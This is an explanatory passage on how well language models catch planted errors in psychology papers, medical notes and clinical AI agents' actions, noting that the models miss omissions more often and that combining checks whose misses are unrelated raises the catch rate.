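Language models can do some of the harder checks, but their results vary. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so a person using these systems might have to read many needless warnings to find the errors.

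Fox and colleagues found the same weakness in models that check medical notes. They gave each model two versions of a note, one with an error and one without, and recorded how often it scored the faulty version lower, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Eight variants of the check did this 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing. Asking the model to list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note worked better, but the best method still caught only 37% of the notes with missing facts and wrongly flagged 6% of complete ones.

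Human reviewers may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues note that the doctors in the patient-message experiment caught omissions about as often as other errors, though they rarely caught either. A doctor who saw the patient can remember an allergy that is missing from the note, while a model has to detect that a sentence is missing.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* argues that two imperfect checks work well together only if they miss different errors. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested this on planted faults in the actions of clinical AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as ordering tests. Fixed rules caught 71% of the faults, and a majority vote of language models caught 87%. Together they caught 97%, about the rate expected if their misses were unrelated.

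The same arithmetic applies when a person and a program both check for errors. If the pharmacist catches 60% of wrong doses and a program catches 71%, they catch 88% together, provided their misses are unrelated. If the pharmacist notices only errors that the program has already caught, the total stays at 71%.
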